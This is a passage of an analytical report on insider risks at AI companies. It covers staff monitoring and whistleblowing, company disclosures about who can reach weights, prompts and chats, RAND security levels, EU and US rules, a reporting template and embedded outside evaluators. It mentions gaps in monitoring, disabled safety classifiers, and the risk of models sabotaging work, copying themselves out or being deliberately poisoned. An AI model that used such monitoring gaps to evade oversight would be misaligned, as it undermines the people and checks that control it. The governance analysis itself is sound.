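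But monitoring gives the people who watch the logs a great deal of power over everyone else, and a manager could use the logs to find out who complained. Monitoring can also create grievances. One executive in the earlier case studies turned to hacking after security staff treated him in a way he found humiliating. In the example above, a hundred innocent people come under suspicion for every four or five offenders. Some of those innocent people may lose work if a vendor finds it simpler to replace a flagged freelancer than to investigate.

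Monitoring is especially risky for staff who want to report a danger. A trust-and-safety reviewer who suspects that her company is ignoring credible threats of violence might investigate by opening cases that nobody assigned to her, reading another team's documents and perhaps saving copies. In the logs, this would look like data theft. A detector such as Facade would be working correctly if it ranked her as highly suspicious, because it measures how unusual an access is, not the reason for it. Limits on access cause a similar problem, since a reviewer who can see only her own cases may never learn that the others were ignored too.

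Secrecy also weakens security. If employees think that reporting a problem will count against them, the company loses their tips, which exposed nearly a quarter of the fraud cases that the ACFE studied. Contractors may have the most to fear, because a vendor can often stop sending them work without giving a reason. The law protects some people who report wrongdoing, but a worker who has to ask a lawyer whether it covers her may well keep quiet.

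A company can reduce the conflict without giving up its logs:

- It can let a worker ask an independent office to preserve a document or a log entry, so that she doesn't have to copy it. The person who revealed Project Lily gave journalists users' real prompts. With such an office, somebody could have raised the same concern without taking anyone's private words out of the company.
- It can accept reports through a website run by an outside body and reachable from a private phone, and tell its monitoring team not to search for contact with regulators or lawyers.
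- It can require a second person, from outside the employee's chain of management, to approve any search of her activity, and log the search. That applies two-person approval to the people who do the monitoring.
- It can write the same rights into vendors' contracts, with a ban on dropping a worker for a report made in good faith.

None of this protects someone who publishes users' chats or model weights, even if they describe it as whistleblowing. A preserved copy helps only if the independent office can act against senior management, which an office that reports to the chief executive probably can't.

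Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators whether staff have a confidential way to report that an outsider is targeting them. A support agent who has received a bribe offer or a threat needs quick help from the company's own security team. But a reviewer who thinks the company itself is the danger needs to report to someone outside it, and may not report at all if both kinds of report go to the same inbox.

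Companies also have to decide how much to tell staff about the monitoring. Google published Facade's design and released its code, which suggests that a detector can still work when some details are public. A company can tell staff what it logs, who may look at the logs and how to contest a flag, while keeping secret the thresholds and which records are planted. Honest workers need to know the rules, and disclosing that some customers in the queue are fake makes anyone planning misuse more likely to hesitate.

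## What AI companies disclose and what the law requires

Employees learn about their company's defences by working there, but customers and regulators rely on what the company publishes or must disclose by law. So far, these disclosures deal mainly with misbehaving models and stolen weights, and much less with a support agent who reads chats or a prompt engineer who skips a review.

### Five questions about staff

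The table compares companies' published statements on five questions. Anthropic has its own column because its risk reports are unusually detailed. The last column gives only examples, so a company missing from a row may still have published something on the subject.

| Question | Anthropic | Examples from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Staff whose request a second employee has approved; number not disclosed | Google describes temporary, approved access to powerful roles across its systems in general |
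| Who can change prompts and safeguards? | People review code before it enters shared codebases; the company logs changes to the prompts it publishes | xAI promised in 2025 that employees could not change Grok's prompt without review |
| Who can read chats? | Designated trust-and-safety staff, for enforcement; "a small number" of people, for training; exact numbers not disclosed | OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside providers, and says it logs their access; Google tells Gemini users that people review some chats |
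| What do they say about contractors? | Vendors vetted the people on its feedback platforms, and Anthropic says many vendors' screening was too weak | OpenAI requires privacy and security training before access; Meta says it limits what contractors see |
| Which insiders are out of scope? | "Sophisticated insiders" | OpenAI says its safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside |

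OpenAI's statement in the last row, which Delaney and colleagues quote from the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, sets an aim without showing that the company has met it, so the row doesn't show that OpenAI is doing better than Anthropic. Anthropic's statement is more useful because it names people its defences are not built to stop.

Whether Anthropic reviews edits to a system prompt depends on where it keeps the prompt. According to its February 2026 report, people review the large majority of the important code used to build and run its models, but only some of its research code. A system prompt stored with the reviewed code would go through the same process, while one that staff edit in a separate tool might not. A Claude model also checks whether proposed changes do what their authors say. For prompts, this check could catch someone who labels an edit "fix typo" but adds a sentence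 recommending a brand of painkiller.

The February report also describes a monitor for Claude Code, the tool Anthropic's staff most often use to let a model edit files and run commands. The monitor checked at least a tenth of those actions for more than 90 per cent of employees. The others had opted out, some because they were using the tool on users' data, whose privacy the monitor couldn't yet protect. Some of the staff who handled users' data were therefore among the least monitored. The monitor is meant to catch misbehaving models, but its records could also show what an employee had asked a model to do.

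Anthropic said on 31 August 2026 that it had since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced AI agents. Two weeks earlier, according to ai.rud.is, the company had acknowledged in its August risk report that monitoring did not cover every employee and that there were simple ways to disable it.

Anthropic relies on vetting the users of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national security work. They need at least a Secret clearance, and in February Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. For eleven months, Anthropic's feedback platforms had no working biology classifiers, and the contractors using the platforms were not adequately vetted.

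### Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

The February report describes ASL-3, a set of protections for Anthropic's more capable models. The protections aim to stop "unsophisticated insiders" and most thieves who don't work for a government, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, from stealing the weights. Sophisticated insiders and governments with the most advanced hacking techniques were out of scope, because stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

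A footnote defines "sophisticated insiders" as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition is based on access, although the word "sophisticated" suggests skill or training by a foreign intelligence service. It therefore covers a newly hired engineer who may request an hour on such a system, but not a skilled hacker at the support desk who has no access and can't request it.

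Most intermediate-privilege staff are unsophisticated by this definition, so Anthropic's protections are supposed to hold against them. But the protections guard the model weights, which these staff can't reach anyway. The statement doesn't cover whether a reviewer could copy chats or a prompt engineer could add an unapproved line to a prompt.

Elsewhere the same report words the exclusion differently, as "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to those systems, so someone who can only request temporary access might still be in scope. The difference became more important in 2026, when Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. An engineer who lost standing access but can still request temporary access might now be in scope under this wording, but remains out of scope under the other. It is also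 unclear whether the definition includes staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services run Claude.

Anthropic's later documents do not withdraw the exclusion. ai.rud.is reports that the August edition repeats it and adds that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard. Both editions list ten security controls for the weights. The February list had one marked redaction, on the rule that a second employee must approve access. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six controls without identifying which ones, so readers can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

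The 31 August post doesn't mention the exclusion. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The limit gives insiders fewer chances to misuse that model, but it doesn't change who is in scope.

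Anthropic's August report does cover one danger closer to the work of raters and prompt engineers. Its contents page lists a claim, absent from the February report, that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. thezvi explains that the term means misalignment somebody causes on purpose, for instance by poisoning training data. But the rating concerns contributions to a catastrophe, so a rater who biased the model's advice on blood-pressure tablets would hardly affect the rating.

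### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. A company can use the levels to work out what it needs to protect its weights from a given attacker.

RAND has since applied the same scale to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, these are worth stealing because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The table shows the attackers at each level and the measures from this report that are most relevant to staff.

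| Level | Attacker | Measures that bear on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice; the first limits on how much each person knows |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A formal insider-threat programme; rules for handling data by sensitivity |
| 4 and 5 | Governments, up to the top-priority operations of the most capable | Vetting to government standards; isolated facilities; limits on researchers' travel and communication |

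Companies can probably reach level 3 without changing much about how they work. Levels 4 and 5 would reshape a company and might require government help. They would also be very impractical for a large pool of freelance raters who work from home and leave after a few months.

Insights are harder to protect than weights. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its network, but someone may be able to pass on an insight in one sentence over dinner. The specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels. Yet formal insider-threat programmes begin only at level 3. A company that stops at level 2 because it fears only weak attackers may therefore neglect a route that even they can use.

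Both frameworks chiefly address theft and leaks, so they are a poor guide to protecting a model's behaviour. A framework about secrecy would put a published system prompt at the lowest level because it isn't worth stealing, but the prompt still needs strong protection against unauthorised changes.

The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend in their 2026 report is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know the whole. This limits what any one person can leak, but it could also make such changes to prompts harder to notice, because fewer colleagues would see them.

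### What the laws cover

Three sets of rules cover risks from models that companies use internally: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits starting in 2028. The table shows how each would likely apply to three kinds of insider problem.

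| | Unapproved prompt edit | Contractor reading chats | Disabled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Only if it could contribute to large-scale harm | Unlikely; data-protection law applies instead | Yes, if it guards against large-scale harm |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it could contribute to a catastrophe | No | Yes, if the company's published plan relies on it; reportable only in extreme cases |
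| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's audits | Depends on what the auditor examines | Unlikely | More likely than the other two |

The EU Code has the most direct provision on insiders. Companies that sign it must "protect against insider threats", including a model that sabotages work or copies itself out of the company. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office and justify accepting the risks that remain. The Code binds only its signatories, though other developers of the most capable models must still show that they comply with the AI Act. These duties concern "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm, so they would cover a prompt edit that told a chatbot to help people build weapons but almost certainly not one that favoured a particular painkiller.

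California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from internal use and describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The provision on weights covers tampering by insiders, but it doesn't extend to prompts.

The law's definition of catastrophe also excludes most of the cases in earlier sections. It requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve specific behavior by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Neither of the unapproved edits to Grok in 2025 came close to meeting this definition.

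A disabled classifier is the hardest of the three to judge. Delaney and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan, so much depends on its wording. If a company commits to running classifiers on all traffic to a model, the plan covers the contractors who rate the model's answers, but a commitment limited to public products may not. A gap that led to no known harm, such as the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, probably wouldn't count as an incident that a company must report. California gives companies 15 days to report incidents that do count, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The EU Code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity.

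New York's text is substantially identical to California's, according to Delaney and colleagues, so it should lead to the same answers.

Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. If the auditor tests the safeguards on one randomly chosen day, the chance of catching an eleven-month gap is about 92 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for an access route that stays open for two weeks and 0.3 per cent for a prompt edit that lasts a day. An auditor can review the whole year if there are logs, but there were none for Anthropic's disabled classifiers.

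These AI laws do little for someone whose chats a contractor has read, but older laws do more. Data-protection law governs such reading in Europe, and the case against Ring shows that American consumer-protection law can cover staff looking at customers' private material. Leaving this to privacy regulators makes some sense, because they know the subject. However, the same lax permissions can let a contractor both read chats and use a model without its classifiers, so privacy and AI regulators may each see only half of the problem.

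### A template for reporting on insiders

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into a report on internal use. Delaney and colleagues wrote a template for these reports, designed to suit all three sets of rules. Under the template, a company first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safety filters. If so, the company asks whether the system undermines its existing argument that internal use is safe. If it does, the company reports to the regulator within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months.

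The part on insiders asks for the following:

- **Access:** the rules for who may use an internal model, retrain it or reach its weights, with rough headcounts for each and for versions with reduced safety filters.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company logs every interaction with its internal models and whether software searches the logs for unusual patterns.
- **Vetting and violations:** a summary of background checks for high-risk jobs, any breaches of security rules by staff, malicious or not, and how many people the company has flagged as a concern.
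- **Testing and incidents:** the results of tests in which people play malicious insiders, some with a foreign government's help, and an account of any real breaches and the response.

A company that leaves something out should say why, because a regulator otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

The headcounts are probably the most useful item, since they are easy to collect and hard to disguise with vague language. But they help only if the company takes them from its systems rather than its policies. At Anthropic, a count of the people whose traffic bypassed the biology classifiers would have been about 50,000, far more than its exemption policy implied.

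The template needs more categories for intermediate-privilege staff. It covers who can use, retrain or copy a model, but its access counts have no separate line for people who can edit a system prompt, change a classifier's threshold or read users' chats. Delaney and colleagues explicitly exclude harm that insiders cause without using an internal model, such as a bribed support agent copying customers' records. That exclusion suits a template about catastrophic risks, but a company could add lines for these three kinds of access to its headcount with very little extra work.

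### Secrecy and outside checking

Delaney and colleagues want companies to submit the part on insiders as a confidential annex, so that it can't guide a malicious employee. They compare the annex to the reports of hackers hired to test a company's defences. Companies rarely publish those reports.

AI adds another reason for caution about disclosure, because a misbehaving model could use a published list of monitoring weaknesses just as a dishonest employee could. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of its public August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

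The argument is strong for some details, such as which records are planted or which computers are unmonitored, but much weaker for others. A criminal gains little from learning that 300 people can edit a prompt, while a business customer or a regulator learns a lot. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a protection system should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. A rule that two people must approve every prompt edit, for example, works just as well when everybody knows about it.

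Keeping a text from the public also does little to stop insiders if the full version circulates inside the company. Anthropic (2025) shared the redacted parts of its first risk report, a pilot about sabotage by models, with its technical employees generally and with outside reviewers. That was a sensible way to find mistakes, and the report wasn't mainly about staff. But if a company shared an annex on insiders as widely, its readers would include the people most able to misuse it. The company has to restrict the annex internally too, which leaves fewer colleagues to point out its mistakes.

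Redaction can also change the impression a report gives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The two versions are consistent, but readers of the public one would have been more certain than the company was. Redaction could easily have the same effect on a sentence about how well a company monitors its contractors.

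An AI company can let a trusted outsider read everything and publish a verdict. Anthropic has tried this in several forms, mostly with METR. It shared an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, relied only on the company's internal text. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

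Reading a full report is still a weak check on a company that doesn't know its own weaknesses. Even with an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February report, a reviewer could not have learned that the classifiers were off on the feedback platforms without looking at the traffic.

A newer arrangement is more promising. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customers' data and legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Johnson reports that by the end of November, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also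 had evaluators inside the company.

METR is to report on Anthropic's incidents and practices as well as its models, so it could count the staff who can edit prompts and read chats. It may not do so, since its reviews so far have mostly covered models. The arrangement is also voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty. thezvi notes that a trust with the power to order an outside review of the August report had not done so.

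A regulator that receives confidential annexes could do some of the same work for every company and compare the companies. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on whether the regulator has staff who can assess the annexes. A regulator can also publish totals, such as how many companies require a second person to approve prompt edits, without exposing any company's defences.

Outside evaluators with this kind of access are insiders too. Adding six people to a workforce of thousands increases the risk very little, and their findings may well reduce it. They still need the same access limits and logging as everyone else. The forum member whose credentials reportedly let a group of hobbyists use Mythos Preview also worked for a firm that evaluated Anthropic's models.
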